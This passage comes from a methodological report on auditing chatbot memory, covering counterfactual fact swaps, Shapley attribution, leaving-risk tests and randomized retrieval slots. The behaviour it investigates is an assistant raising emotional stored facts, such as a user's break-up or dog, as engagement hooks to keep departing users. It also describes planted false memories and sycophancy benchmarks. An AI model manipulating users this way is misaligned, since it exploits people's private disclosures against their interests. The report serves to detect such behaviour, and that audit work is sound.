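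An auditor could also use the same records to trace a memory forward. Starting from an entry such as "has a dog called Milo", they could find later chats in which ChatGPT mentions Milo before the user does, and note what the user had asked for. This would show how often ChatGPT brings up stored facts in response to real requests. None of these three studies reports such a count, so the method remains a proposal. The count would also have gaps, because the entries come from ChatGPT's older list of saved memories, and a fact that reached the context through a background summary might have no entry. Claude's exports include its memory entries, so the method may work for Claude too.

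Donors choose to take part, so they may not be typical users. Their chats also contain private information about other people, who had no say in the donation. More than a quarter of the users with stored memories had entries that identified someone else, such as a child, a colleague or an ex-partner.

### Testing in the app or through the API

Skipping the app would be much cheaper. Auditors could write the four facts into a prompt and send it thousands of times through the API, which developers' software uses to call a model. But the results might not hold for the app itself.

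Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical prompts to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the API and the website. Across nine benchmarks, accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API, and repeated answers were slightly more consistent (96.9% agreement against 94.8%). One benchmark tests sycophancy by telling the story of a dispute from opposite sides and checking whether the model agrees with the storyteller both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28 points worse on it through the website than through the API, and one version of Gemini scored 19 points worse. If other ingratiating behaviour varies in the same way, an API test could greatly understate how much of it users see in the app.

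Wang and colleagues tried to close the gap by adding publicly circulated copies of the products' hidden instructions. This made the API's consistency more like the website's, but the average absolute difference in accuracy fell only from 6.5 to 6.4 points. Changing the settings for randomness and reasoning didn't reliably help either. The companies may also have been running different versions of a model on the API and the website, but the researchers could not check this.

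They had switched memory off throughout, so the gap appeared without any stored facts. To imitate an assistant with memory through the API, an auditor would also have to reproduce how the product selects facts and words them in the context, and companies don't publish those details in full. An auditor can still use the API to try many requests, find the ones most likely to prompt an unneeded mention of a stored fact, and then repeat those in the app.

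Repeating prompts in a live product takes time. Wang and colleagues sent at most 150 prompts every three hours to respect the providers' limits and avoid triggering bot detection. At that rate, requesting 430 packing lists would take most of a working day. They also warn that a product's terms of service may restrict this kind of automation, even for research, so an outside auditor may need either the company's permission or legal advice.

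## Changing one fact or one circumstance and comparing replies

An auditor who has counted how often Milo appears in packing lists still doesn't know what those lists would have looked like if the assistant had no record of him. A counterfactual audit addresses this by changing one thing, such as one stored fact, holding the rest fixed and comparing the replies. For any feature of a reply that an auditor can count or score,

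effect of a fact = average with the fact − average without it

The subtraction makes little difference for surfacing, because an assistant with no record of Milo will almost never name him. It matters much more for silent influence. In an example with invented figures, if 15% of packing lists include a comforting remark when the break-up is in the store and 7% do when it isn't, the effect is 8 percentage points, even if none of the remarks refers to the break-up.

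The averages have to cover many replies because models choose their words partly at random, so the same input can produce different replies. Results can also vary between calls with identical context for other reasons, such as rounding and the way a server groups requests, as *Dual-Grained Agent Memory and Shapley Context Attribution for Multimodal Agentic Learner* (2026) notes. It is simplest to compare only first replies, because each reply may influence what the user writes next, making the two conversations less alike.

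### Removing, replacing and swapping facts

The simplest test is to remove the fact. Since deleting a fact can leave traces, an outside auditor would compare accounts that have it with new accounts that never received it. This measures the total effect of storing the fact, including side effects. If the system always retrieves three facts, for example, it will replace the break-up with another, perhaps the one about the dog, Milo. The auditor would then be comparing replies that draw on the break-up with replies that draw on Milo. If the system never retrieves the fact, removing it will show no effect, even if the model would have used it when given it.

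Replacing the fact with a neutral one avoids some of these problems. "Recently went through a break-up" might become "recently changed electricity supplier". Neither affects what to pack, and the store stays the same size, so a difference in the replies should come from the content of the fact. *Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Srivastava, 2026) combines replacement with removal, scoring a model's answer with no memory, with one memory, and with an altered version of that memory. If the altered version helps just as much, the details of the original probably didn't matter.

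An auditor can also swap in another user's fact. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), an early swap test, compared replies to the same prompt when only the user's name differed. For the packing list, the auditor might replace the break-up with another test user's falling-out with a sister. If the replies are just as consoling, the assistant is probably responding to emotional facts in general rather than to anything particular about this traveller.

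Xu and colleagues made similar comparisons in HUSH-Bench, scoring from 0 to 100 how far replies used a person's history without being asked. With only a neutral preference in memory, four models scored between 0 and 2. With only the sensitive fact planted in that person's own history, they scored between 13 and 49. With sensitive history borrowed from a different case, which had no bearing on the request, they scored between 7 and 63, and two of the four used the borrowed history more than the person's own. This suggests that sensitivity can make a model more likely to use a memory, whether or not the memory is relevant. But the memories also differed in content and relevance, and the scoring allowed for ordinary personalization, which may have kept the neutral scores low.

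### Memory that changes behaviour without guiding it

A difference between two replies doesn't show that the model used the fact sensibly. Zhang, Xiang and Chen (2026) demonstrate this in *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It*, using robot-control software that keeps a memory of what the robot has done. In one simulated task, a robot picks up a block from one of two trays and later has to return it to the same tray. Both trays are empty by then, so the software needs its memory to choose the right one. The team built 64 pairs of histories that began at different trays and ended in exactly the same scene. They then gave the software each memory in turn, with the same random seed, and recorded the movement it chose.

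Changing the memory changed the movement in all 64 pairs. The robot headed for the right tray in 73% of decisions, but it did so with both memories and all three random seeds in only 20 pairs. In a later stage of a second task, which involved swapping two blocks, changing the memory changed the movement in all 24 pairs, but the robot never chose a different tray. The software had completed 20 of 20 qualifying runs on the first task and 19 of 20 on the second, so its overall success rate did not reveal these failures.

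The same could happen with a packing list. Removing the stored fact about the knee injury might reorder the items and change the greeting without adding or dropping a knee brace, yet a program that compared the two texts would report an effect. Auditors should write down beforehand what each fact ought to change, such as adding a brace or a bag with wheels for the knee injury. They can then check whether the reply changed in that way, whether the list got better, and how often both happened over repeated runs. The break-up shouldn't change the list, so any consistent difference deserves a closer look.

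Zhang, Xiang and Chen also checked that their own editing wasn't causing the differences. When they rebuilt a robot's memory from its own history partway through a run, the robot still completed the task in 47 of 48 runs. When they used the history of a run with a different target, the robot failed all 48 and went for the other run's target every time. An auditor can run a similar check by deleting the fact about the break-up, entering it again in the same words and confirming that the replies stay the same.

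In their tests on a physical robot, changing the random seed altered the planned movement almost nine times as much as swapping the memory did. Repeating the comparison matters because a single one would have measured mostly chance.

### Separating the quality of a reply from the effect of memory

A reply written with a stored fact may be better than one written without it for reasons unrelated to the fact. *ConMem* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses two judges to deal with this. Its method decides whether an assistant should store a fact at all. In the paper's opening example, a user asks for a restaurant that will suit a vegetarian colleague, and the assistant records that the user is vegetarian. Three weeks later, the user wants a steakhouse for a birthday, and the assistant filters out the beef.

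To catch such mistakes, ConMem has a language model write three future requests for each candidate memory. The memory should help with one and make no difference to another. In the third, something has changed, such as the person the request is about, so using the memory could do harm. The model answers each request once with the memory and once without it, under the same settings.

One judge then picks the better reply without knowing which had the memory. A second judge, which sees the memory, decides whether it changed the reply and whether its use was helpful, unnecessary or risky. The memory gains points only if the reply with it was better and the memory was responsible. It loses points for unnecessary or risky use, and ConMem stores it if its average score over the three requests is positive. Another judge settles ties.

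The team tested ConMem on 1,079 candidate memories that people had marked as worth storing or not. It agreed with them 75% of the time, more than any of the four methods it was compared with. But people wanted to store 72% of the memories, so a system that stored everything would have done nearly as well. ConMem kept 89% of the memories people wanted and rejected only 39% of those they didn't. It did worst on some of the mistakes that matter most to an audit of over-personalization, rejecting 13% of the 31 memories people had faulted for use in the wrong context and 27% of the 11 faulted for overusing private information.

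The results also stayed the same when the team halved the penalty for unneeded personalization or raised it by half. The most likely explanation is that the model seldom used a memory where it didn't belong, because its instructions were to use memories only where relevant. A deployed assistant may have looser instructions.

The evidence for using separate judges is stronger than the evidence from the overall score. Accuracy fell from 75% to 55% without the judge that decided whether the memory caused a change, and to 73% without the judge of quality. ConMem compares only one pair of replies per request, so chance differences in quality are common, and the attribution judge stops the method from crediting them to the memory. Averaging over many replies would even out these differences, but an audit of attachment would still need to judge the packing advice alone and, separately, what the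 stored facts contributed.

### Facts that stand in for each other

Removing facts one at a time can miss an effect. Suppose the traveller's store also contains "is moving out of the flat they shared with their partner". Of the packing lists, 12% include a comforting remark when the store contains the break-up, the move or both, compared with 4% when it contains neither. An auditor who removes only the break-up still finds a rate of 12%, because the move has the same effect, and removing only the move gives the same result. Each fact appears to have no effect, although removing both would lower the rate by 8 percentage points.

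In *MeClear*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) prove that removing one memory at a time fails to expose two harmful memories that can stand in for each other. To measure the effect in practice, they planted false memories in an AI agent's context and tried to find them this way. In one case the right answer was December 2023, but two differently worded memories both gave January. Removal found 68% of the false memories planted singly, but only 12% of those planted in pairs that repeated each other.

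Their remedy uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among players who act together. The auditor starts with none of the facts, adds them one at a time, and notes how much each one changes the result. The auditor then repeats this in different orders and averages each fact's changes. Whichever of our two facts is added first raises the rate of comforting remarks by 8 points, and the other adds nothing, so each averages 4 points.

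The opposite problem arises when facts matter only in combination. An assistant that knows about both the break-up and the dog might ask whether the user's ex is looking after Milo. If it does so in 6% of lists, and never with only one of the facts, removing either fact takes away all 6 points. Adding up the two effects gives 12, twice the real total. Yang and colleagues look for both problems by calculating

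interaction = rate with both − rate with A only − rate with B only + rate with neither

For the break-up and the move, this is 12 − 12 − 12 + 4 = −8, and a negative result means the facts overlap. For the break-up and Milo, it is 6 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 6, and a positive result means they work together.

Testing every combination of facts soon becomes impractical, because four facts give 16 combinations and 40 give over a trillion. Yang and colleagues tried only 16 random orders for each set of retrieved memories, which was enough to find 83% of the false memories planted in pairs. An outside auditor, who may need a separate account for every combination, could start by removing a whole topic, such as everything about the relationship, and test single facts only if that changes the reply. Srivastava adds each memory on its own to an empty context. This would reveal the effects of the break-up and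 the move, but would miss the question about Milo and the ex.

Ordinary usage records can't replace such tests. Behnam (2026) shows in *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* that if a system always retrieves two facts together, you can't tell from its log how much each one contributed.

### Two facts that are equally useful

The tests so far measure what effect a fact has, but they give little evidence of why an assistant favours it. To get closer to an explanation, an auditor can compare two facts that are equally useful for the task but differ in emotional charge. One test account might have "takes own pillow because hotel pillows are too soft", and another "takes own pillow because of insomnia since the break-up". Both facts justify putting a pillow on a packing list. If the assistant selects facts only for their use in packing, it should list the pillow equally often in both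 accounts and has no need to repeat the reason in either. The auditor counts how often it repeats the reason in each account.

The two facts have to match in more than usefulness, because length, wording and position can also affect how search software ranks text. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) tested these effects by comparing pairs of passages, with 250 queries per test. The software ranked passages higher if they were short, repeated names, used exact wording or had the answer near the beginning. When several of these biases were combined, even the best models ranked the passage with the answer above a decoy less than 10% of the time. Stored facts are much shorter than these passages, but matching them is easy. The two pillow facts are both nine words long, and the auditor should plant them at the same point in otherwise identical conversations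 and mention them equally often.

The auditor also has to confirm that both facts were stored. A design like the one Fang and colleagues describe, which keeps sessions that had an emotional peak, could keep a conversation about insomnia after a break-up but not one about soft pillows. That difference would be worth reporting, but as a finding about storage rather than about which of two available facts the assistant mentions.

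A single pair can't establish much, because a break-up differs from a soft pillow in many ways besides its emotional charge. The auditor should choose dozens of pairs on different subjects before seeing any replies, calculate the difference in mentions within each pair, and then test whether the average difference is above zero. A limitation of HUSH-Bench is that its neutral and sensitive memories weren't matched in this way.

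If the assistant did bring up emotional facts more often, usefulness couldn't explain the preference. But kindness could explain it just as well as a motive to retain users, so the auditor needs a situation in which the two motives would lead to different behaviour.

### When the user seems about to leave

The moment before a user leaves may be such a situation. A considerate assistant has no obvious reason to bring up a break-up more often because a customer has cancelled, but a company trying to keep the customer might have one. In a leaving-risk test, the auditor keeps the request and the stored facts fixed and changes only how likely it seems that the user will leave. *MemHarness* (2026) includes a similar manipulation for AI agents in simulated households. It keeps a memory fixed and has a model change one detail of the scene so that the memory no longer applies.

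For the packing list, the auditor could add a sentence to the request: "I've cancelled my subscription to you, and it ends on Friday." They should use temporary chats so that the cancellation doesn't become a stored fact and affect every later reply. Here are invented counts of how many replies mentioned each fact, out of 400 replies to the ordinary request and 400 to the request with the extra sentence.

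| Stored fact | Ordinary request | With cancellation | Difference in points (95% confidence interval) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand luggage only | 312 (78%) | 304 (76%) | −2 (−7.8 to 3.8) | 0.50 |
| Knee injury | 100 (25%) | 108 (27%) | 2 (−4.1 to 8.1) | 0.52 |
| Break-up | 20 (5%) | 48 (12%) | 7 (3.2 to 10.8) | 0.0004 |
| Dog called Milo | 40 (10%) | 60 (15%) | 5 (0.4 to 9.6) | 0.03 |

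The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the cancellation had no effect. Researchers often treat anything below 0.05 as significant, but this example makes four comparisons. Even if the cancellation affected none of them, the chance of at least one p-value falling below 0.05 could be as high as about 19%. To account for this, the Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.0125. The p-value for the break-up is well below this threshold, but the one for Milo is above it. The result for Milo could still be real, and the auditor could check by repeating the test with new replies.

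These intervals treat all 800 replies as independent. If the replies come from 20 accounts, those from the same account will resemble each other because they draw on the same store. The auditor should then send both versions of the request from every account, calculate the difference for each account, and base the interval on how much the 20 differences vary. Zhang, Xiang and Chen handled their robots similarly, treating each pair of histories, rather than each movement, as the independent unit.

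Coders could count "engagement hooks" as well as mentions. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which judged 26 models on several kinds of unhealthy social behaviour, defines these hooks as tactics that prolong a conversation, encourage return visits or foster emotional dependency beyond what the user asked for. Its benchmark doesn't test stored facts, but coders could apply the definition to packing lists. "Who will look after Milo while you're away?" is a possible hook. "I already know how you like to pack" could be one too, since it reminds a departing user what they would lose, so a company could also use practical facts to keep people.

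### Innocent reasons for warmth at a goodbye

People are often warmer when they part, and an assistant that has learned from human conversation may be too, so a goodbye alone is a poor test of motive. Training on users' reactions taught Meta's chatbot to say goodbye more often. Such training could also increase emotional reminders at a farewell, even if the reminders didn't make anyone stay.

A cancellation can also bring up the break-up by accident, because a message about ending a subscription may resemble a stored fact about ending a relationship. The auditor can test these explanations by adding different sentences to the same request:

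| Added sentence | Farewell? | Could the company lose the user? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| "I've cancelled my subscription to you, and it ends on Friday." | No | Yes |
| "That's all for today, speak tomorrow!" | Yes | No |
| "I've cancelled my gym membership, and it ends on Friday." | No | No |

If the break-up comes up just as often after "speak tomorrow", a friendly goodbye is enough to explain the increase. The wording is the likely cause if the break-up comes up just as often after the gym sentence. Retention is the better explanation only if mentions rise clearly more after the cancelled subscription than after either of these. Collecting 400 replies to each of the four requests would take about 32 hours at the pace Wang and colleagues kept on chatbot websites.

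The auditor should also count kind remarks that use no stored facts. If those double along with mentions of the break-up, the assistant may simply have become warmer in general. A user who cancels might also seem unhappy or short of money, which could prompt sympathy. To check, the auditor can add a test message that says "My employer is closing this account on Friday". This user is leaving too, but no reminder could change the decision. Fewer mentions of the break-up here than after an ordinary cancellation would strengthen the case that the assistant brings it up to keep the user from leaving. Equal numbers would be harder to interpret, because a model that had picked up this habit in training might respond the same way to both messages.

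Finding no increase wouldn't clear the assistant either. A company could build attachment by having its assistant ask about people's dogs in every conversation, long before they think of leaving. The assistant would then ask departing users no more often than others, so it would pass the test.

No published study has run the matched-pair test or the leaving-risk test on the memory of a deployed assistant. De Freitas and colleagues sent scripted farewells to real companion apps but did not vary what the apps remembered. HUSH-Bench did vary memory, and a quarter of its 2,400 prompts are "disengagement requests", in which the user asks for some distance, a shorter answer or a lighter tone. Xu and colleagues break down the results by type of prompt only for DeepSeek's model. Giving that model memories led to more unrequested use of personal history in reply to disengagement requests, but the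 largest increases came with casual questions and mild complaints. This is weak evidence that leaving has no special effect, because the disengagement requests also differed from the other prompts in subject and wording.

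## Randomizing which facts the assistant sees

A test account can show that an assistant mentions a break-up more often after the user cancels, but not whether the mention makes people return, because the auditor decides when the test account comes back. Measuring that effect requires studying real users. The company's existing records of what its users did aren't enough, because the retrieval software didn't choose the facts in each conversation at random.

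### What ordinary logs leave out

Suppose a company compares conversations that had the break-up in the context with conversations that didn't. The system retrieves the break-up mostly when users write about related topics, such as loneliness or a cancelled holiday. People who write such messages may be more likely than others to return the next day, whatever the assistant replies. An analyst can adjust for this only if the log records the differences between the two groups that affect whether users return.

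No adjustment helps with a fact that the system never retrieves. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Causal Memory Policy*, give an example from LongMemEval, a benchmark of questions about long chat histories. The question is which streaming service the user started using most recently, and the answer is Disney+. A message about a free trial of Disney+ ranked 23rd of 458 for similarity to the question, but the model read only the top six. In 90 trials, the researchers deleted messages from the store at random and repeated the search. The model received the same text each time, so the Disney+ message's measured effect and its standard error were both zero. When they put the message into the context themselves six times, they estimated an effect of +0.70 on a score from 0 to 1, with a standard error of 0.33.

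Random deletion fails here because a message ranked 23rd reaches the top six only if at least 17 of the 22 above it are deleted. If each has a 10% chance of deletion, this happens less than once in a hundred million trials.

Systems that learn from their own logs can make the gap permanent. *UpliftMem* (2026) points out that only the memories a system selects get feedback, so nothing corrects a mistakenly low estimate for the rest. *MEMOIR* (2026) counters this by giving a bonus to rarely retrieved memories. But the bonus depends on past use rather than random selection, so an auditor can't tell from it how likely each fact was to appear. In a simulation in *When to Forget* (2026), a system that learned from its own retrievals made estimates about as accurate as those from purely random retrieval, though its retrieval was partly random, so every memory had some chance of selection.

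### An effect in two parts

Behnam and Wang separate the chance that a fact gets into the context from what it does there. For a given request,

U(m) = P(m) × U_R(m)

Here m is a stored fact, U(m) is the total effect of having it in the store, and P(m) is the probability that the system retrieves it for this request. U_R(m) is its effect once retrieved, meaning the average outcome with m in the context minus the average outcome without it. Adding m replaces the lowest-ranked fact, and removing m brings in the next fact in the ranking, so the number of facts in the context stays the same.

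Suppose, with invented numbers, the system retrieves the break-up for 5% of packing lists, and having it in the context raises the chance of a return visit by 4 percentage points. The total effect is 0.05 × 4, or 0.2 percentage points. For a fact like the Disney+ message, P(m) is zero, so the total effect is also zero. An auditor who wants to know why a system retrieves some facts more often than others needs U_R, because U already includes those retrieval rates.

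Positivity is the condition that every fact under study has some chance of being retrieved. Measuring U_R also requires that the fact have some chance of being left out. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* distinguishes two ways for data to violate positivity. Some combinations are impossible, such as a hysterectomy for someone born without a uterus, and others are possible but missing from the data. The Disney+ message could be in the context, but the ranking keeps it out, so it fits neither description well. More logs from the same retriever would not help, so the experimenter has to change the retrieval.

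### Reserving slots for random facts

Behnam and Wang take a few places in the context away from the ranking and fill them by lot. The design needs six quantities:

- B is the number of stored facts the model reads on each occasion.
- k is the number of those B places reserved for random facts.
- N is the number of facts in the pool from which the random ones come.
- T is the number of occasions in the experiment.
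- n is the number of occasions on which a particular fact gets a reserved place.
- e is that fact's propensity, n ÷ T.

On each occasion, the retriever fills B − k places with its highest-ranked facts, and the other k places go to facts from the pool. The main experiment used B = 6 places, with k = 2 reserved for the pool, over T = 90 occasions. The pool held about 32 facts (N). With 32 facts sharing 180 reserved places, 20 facts get six exposures and 12 get five, in random order. A fact with six exposures has a propensity of 6/90, or about 6.7%. Drawing separately for each fact on each occasion would give the same average, but about a third of the facts would get fewer than five exposures.

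The design doesn't work for facts that rank near the top every time, because they are always in the context, which leaves no cases without them for comparison. One LongMemEval question asks how many babies the user's friends and family had, and a message about newborn twins ranked third of 494 and was in the context on all 90 occasions. The fact about hand luggage would probably cause the same problem in packing lists.

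The researchers also tried a version that sometimes forcibly excluded such messages. This supplied the missing comparison but hardly improved their overall results. They were testing whether the estimates could guide deletion, and the change led their method to delete 10 needed messages instead of 6. An audit should include forced exclusions, because it doesn't delete anything and so avoids this drawback.

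### From weights to two averages

Let Y be the outcome on an occasion, and let Z be 1 if the fact was in the context and 0 if it wasn't. Inverse-propensity weighting divides each outcome by the probability of what happened, so that rarer events count for more. With Σ for a sum over all T occasions, Behnam and Wang's version is

effect = [Σ(Z × Y ÷ e) ÷ Σ(Z ÷ e)] − [Σ((1 − Z) × Y ÷ (1 − e)) ÷ Σ((1 − Z) ÷ (1 − e))]

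The first bracket is the weighted average outcome with the fact, and the second is the weighted average without it. Since e is the same on every occasion, it cancels out:

effect = average Y with the fact − average Y without it

Suppose the break-up is in the context for 6 of 90 conversations. The user returns within a week after 4 of those 6, and after 42 of the other 84. Each conversation with the break-up has a weight of 90/6, or 15, so the first bracket is (4 × 15) ÷ (6 × 15) = 4/6, or 0.67. The second is 42/84, or 0.50. The estimated effect is 17 percentage points.

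The weights matter when the propensity varies. *RegimeCouncil* (2026) describes software that decides whether to use memory, with enough randomness to keep the probability of using it between 5% and 95%. A conversation with memory gets a weight of 20 if that probability was 5%, and about 1.05 if it was 95%. An audit across many users would also need weights, because each fact is shown more often in a store of 10 facts than in a store of 40. The company therefore has to record the propensities.

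The experimenter can also choose unequal propensities. As Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026) describe in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, favouring the options that give the best results makes estimates less noisy, but it risks collecting too little data on options that someone may later want to evaluate. An audit that compares emotional facts with practical ones needs plenty of data on both, so it makes sense to give them similar propensities.

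### Results on the benchmarks

Behnam and Wang tested on public benchmarks, without real users. Annotators had marked which messages each question required. On LongMemEval, the retriever never selected 61 of the 113 required messages (54%), even with random deletions from the store. On LoCoMo, another benchmark of long conversations, it never selected 67% of the 359 required messages. These searches returned six messages from stores of roughly 490 and 590 messages. The rate was about 28% in Mem0, a deployed memory system that returned 20 results at a time. An assistant that puts a summary into every chat would have different gaps, depending on what the summary omits.

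The researchers then checked whether required messages got higher estimated effects than others. They used AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen required message gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen message that wasn't required. Random guessing would score 0.5. AUC was 0.54 with random deletion and 0.66 with reserved slots. The two methods were almost equal (0.655 and 0.658) for messages that the retriever nearly always found, so the improvement came from the messages that random deletion couldn't test.

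An AUC of 0.66 is still modest. The researchers ran a further test on LoCoMo, where they could ask about 30 questions about each conversation. Averaging a message's effect over all the questions gave an AUC of 0.58, while estimating the effect separately for each question gave 0.78. Of 109 required messages, 77 mattered to only one of the 30 questions, so for those messages the average combined one large effect with 29 zeros. An auditor should likewise analyse requests for packing lists separately from requests for soup recipes.

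A message can also be needed to answer a question and still have a negative estimated effect. One question asks how many hours the user has spent gaming in total. A message reporting 10 hours on one game had an estimated effect of −0.26, because a model that sees only part of the total tends to give that part as the answer. A fact's measured effect is an average over the other facts that were in the context with it.

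*RoMeRL* (2026) warns of a related error in systems that credit a success to every memory in the context. With more random exploration, irrelevant memories appear beside useful ones more often and get credit for successes they didn't cause. Comparing occasions with and without a fact avoids this error on average, but a fact shown only six times could easily have appeared with other facts that were unusually helpful or unhelpful.

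### Choosing the pool

Behnam and Wang's pools contained all the required messages, the 20 highest-ranked others, and 10 chosen at random. They could build these pools only because they knew which messages the answers required. They also tried three rules that a real system could follow, but these found almost none of the required messages.

Putting the whole store in the pool doesn't work either, because it would take more packing-list requests than most people will ever make. Showing each of the 487 messages five times, with two reserved places per request, would take 5 × 487 ÷ 2, or about 1,218 requests.

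The problem is easier for an audit of attachment. An auditor comparing emotional with practical facts can draw a random sample of each, whereas Behnam and Wang had to find the few messages that mattered to a question. Some stores are also much smaller. Dash and colleagues counted the saved memories of 65 ChatGPT users and found an average of about 32 entries each, so a pool of 32 would hold a typical list. A system that searches whole chats has far more to choose from.

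### Pooling facts by type

Six exposures are too few to judge a single fact. The standard error of the estimated effect is

√(v₁ ÷ n + v₀ ÷ (T − n))

where v₁ and v₀ are the variances of the outcome with and without the fact. For a yes-or-no outcome that happens about half the time, both variances are 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. With six exposures in 90 conversations, the standard error is √(0.25/6 + 0.25/84), or about 0.21. The 17-point effect in the example above therefore has a 95% confidence interval from about −25 to +58 points. The real uncertainty could be greater, because the formula assumes that the store doesn't change during the experiment.

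Auditors therefore have to pool facts of the same type across users. Suppose emotional facts raise the return rate by 2 percentage points more than practical facts do. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, an auditor would need roughly 10,500 exposures of each type. If each fact had six exposures, one emotional and one practical fact from each of 1,750 users would be enough, provided the exposures were independent and each user had 90 suitable conversations. A large company has enough users for this, but an outside auditor probably doesn't.

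Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) provide evidence in *What Is This Memory Useful For?* that pooled results are more dependable than single ones. They had a model answer factual questions with and without a particular memory, keeping the rest of the context the same. Memories that contained the answer raised scores by 0.33 more than comparable memories that didn't. The difference stayed positive when they placed the memory in random positions, and also when they used another model. But moving a memory within the context changed 10% of the individual verdicts on whether it helped, hurt or made no difference. An audit should therefore also randomize where a fact appears.

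### Return visits as the outcome

The same arithmetic works for any outcome Y, such as whether the reply names the dog, how good the packing advice is, or whether the user returns within a week. Behnam and Wang measured only task success, by comparing the model's answers with the correct ones. No published study has used their design to measure return visits to a deployed assistant, so applying it to return visits is a proposal. It would let an auditor compare a fact's effect on how useful the reply is with its effect on whether the user returns.

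Whether someone returns within a week isn't a useful outcome for every user. Someone who chats every day always returns within a week, so we can't use this outcome to learn which facts matter to that person. The time until the next visit would be more informative for frequent users.

A week may also be too short. In *Evaluating for the Long Term*, Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) report on a workshop with experts from 15 online platforms. They say that on social media, a change in ranking takes about a month to reach half its long-run effect on how many people use the product daily. Participants thought effects rarely change sign over time, except when the change is to quality or relevance. For example, when Bing deliberately made its search results worse, people at first put more effort into rewording their searches, but gradually came back less often. An assistant's irrelevant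 remarks about a break-up could put people off just as slowly.

Health researchers use a similar design, the micro-randomized trial, which randomizes each person many times. In *Reminder Strategies to Improve Meal-Logging Adherence*, a trial protocol, every participant gets a randomly chosen type of reminder at each mealtime, and the outcome is whether they log a meal within two hours. The researchers also plan to check whether the reminders lose their effect as people get used to them.

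Effects at the end of such a trial need a different calculation. *Distal Causal Excursion Effects* (Qian, 2025) estimates how the final outcome would differ if one decision changed and all the others stayed random. Results from a trial of exercise prompts, analyzed with this method, suggested that earlier prompts had a stronger long-term effect on habits than later ones. If the same is true of memory, an audit that includes only established users might miss most of the effect.

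Qian also shows that the effect of a treatment can depend on how often it occurs. Suppose each mention of the break-up raises the final return rate by 4 points, but each pair of mentions in consecutive conversations lowers it by 2 points because the user gets tired of the subject. Let p be the probability of a mention in each conversation. In the middle of the trial, where every conversation has one before it and one after it, the average effect of a mention is 4 − 2 × 2 × p. This is about 3.7 points at p = 1/15 and 0.4 at p = 0.9. An experiment that rarely mentions the break-up could therefore find an effect that would nearly disappear in a product that mentioned it in almost every conversation.

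This is one kind of carry-over, in which one conversation affects the next. An assistant could also ask about Milo on Monday, save the user's answer and use it on Tuesday. Tuesday's conversation would count as one without the original fact about Milo, even though seeing that fact on Monday had influenced it. Carry-over like this often brings the two averages closer together, so their difference understates the effect.

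Researchers have studied carry-over in switchback experiments, which repeatedly turn a treatment on and off for a whole system. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (Hu and Wager, 2022) shows that discarding the data from just after each switch greatly reduces the error. The method assumes that past effects fade, but attachment may well persist and build up.

For outcomes like attachment and return, it would be safer to assign each user to one condition for months. One group could have emotional facts in its reserved places and the other only practical facts. The sample size is then the number of users, not conversations. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) similarly warns that many observations can contain few independent assignments. Detecting a 2-point difference in a return rate near 50% would take about 9,800 users per group. Randomizing each conversation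 separately is still better for outcomes that appear in the reply itself, such as mentions of Milo.

### Showing a model random personal facts

The Chinese video app Kuaishou has randomized a live product in a similar way. For about two weeks, it sometimes replaced a recommended video with a random one (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2022, *KuaiRand*). The dataset records 1,186,059 showings of random videos to 27,285 people, about 43 each. The researchers left out anyone who had seen fewer than 10. That would be a serious mistake in a study of retention, because it would remove many of the people who had stopped using the app. The researchers also kept the probability of a replacement secret for commercial reasons.

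Gao and colleagues write that the insertions took place "without user awareness". A dull video wastes a few seconds, but a stored fact is something personal that the user once told the assistant, and the experiment would put it into a conversation where the product would normally have left it out.

The model might then repeat it. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) cites a benchmark in which leading models had violation rates of up to 69% for personal attributes inappropriate to the task. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) shows that routine replies can also reveal something about facts they never state. If the break-up was in the context when the assistant drafted an email, the recipient might be able to guess it.

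*When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) uses the idea of contextual integrity to examine what disabled people want an assistant to remember. Under this idea, privacy depends on whether information moves in ways that fit the setting where it was shared. Someone might mention a disability to plan a train journey and not want it to influence a cover letter, but random exposure is designed to select facts regardless of the setting they came from.

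The experiment can also make answers worse, because random facts displace relevant ones, which could include a user's food allergy. Behnam and Wang's average score fell from 0.223 to 0.197. The drop was not statistically significant, and it came mainly from two questions that ordinary retrieval had already handled well.

To reduce these risks, a memory experiment could exclude some cases, just as trials of phone prompts exclude times when a participant is driving. It could leave out messages from people in distress, text meant for someone else, health information and anything the user has asked the assistant not to mention. Positivity fails for the excluded cases, so the results wouldn't apply to them. The company should also ask users to opt in, even though volunteers may react differently from other people.

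Some outcomes can be measured without showing users the replies generated with random facts. *RegimeCouncil* describes generating a second reply without memory in the background and scoring both replies against the same feedback. An auditor could generate background replies with random facts in the context, then have coders judge the packing advice and count how often the facts are mentioned. This method can't measure effects on return visits, because users never see the background replies.

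When the outcome is whether users return, a milder experiment would only withhold facts. The retriever would select facts as usual, and the system would randomly omit some of them, except those needed for safety, such as allergies. The experiment would never add a fact to a conversation that the product wouldn't have added anyway. It couldn't measure the effect of facts that the system never retrieves, but it would cover the facts the assistant now brings up, such as a break-up that keeps appearing in packing lists.

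## What audits of recommender systems have shown

Researchers have spent more than a decade auditing recommender systems, the software that chooses which posts, videos or products a person sees. Many of these audits test whether a system selects what users want or what keeps them engaged. This is close to the question of why an assistant mentions a break-up in a packing list. The audit methods need some changes to work on assistants, because a feed ranks existing posts that many people can see, while an assistant draws on one person's private store of facts and writes a new reply each time.

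In 2014 Christian Sandvig and colleagues sorted audits of online platforms into five types. Researchers can read a platform's code, ask users about their experience, send automated queries and save the results, run test accounts, or recruit people to act as testers. Most of the audits below use test accounts or recruited users, because platforms rarely give outsiders full access to their systems.

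### What users engage with and what they say they want

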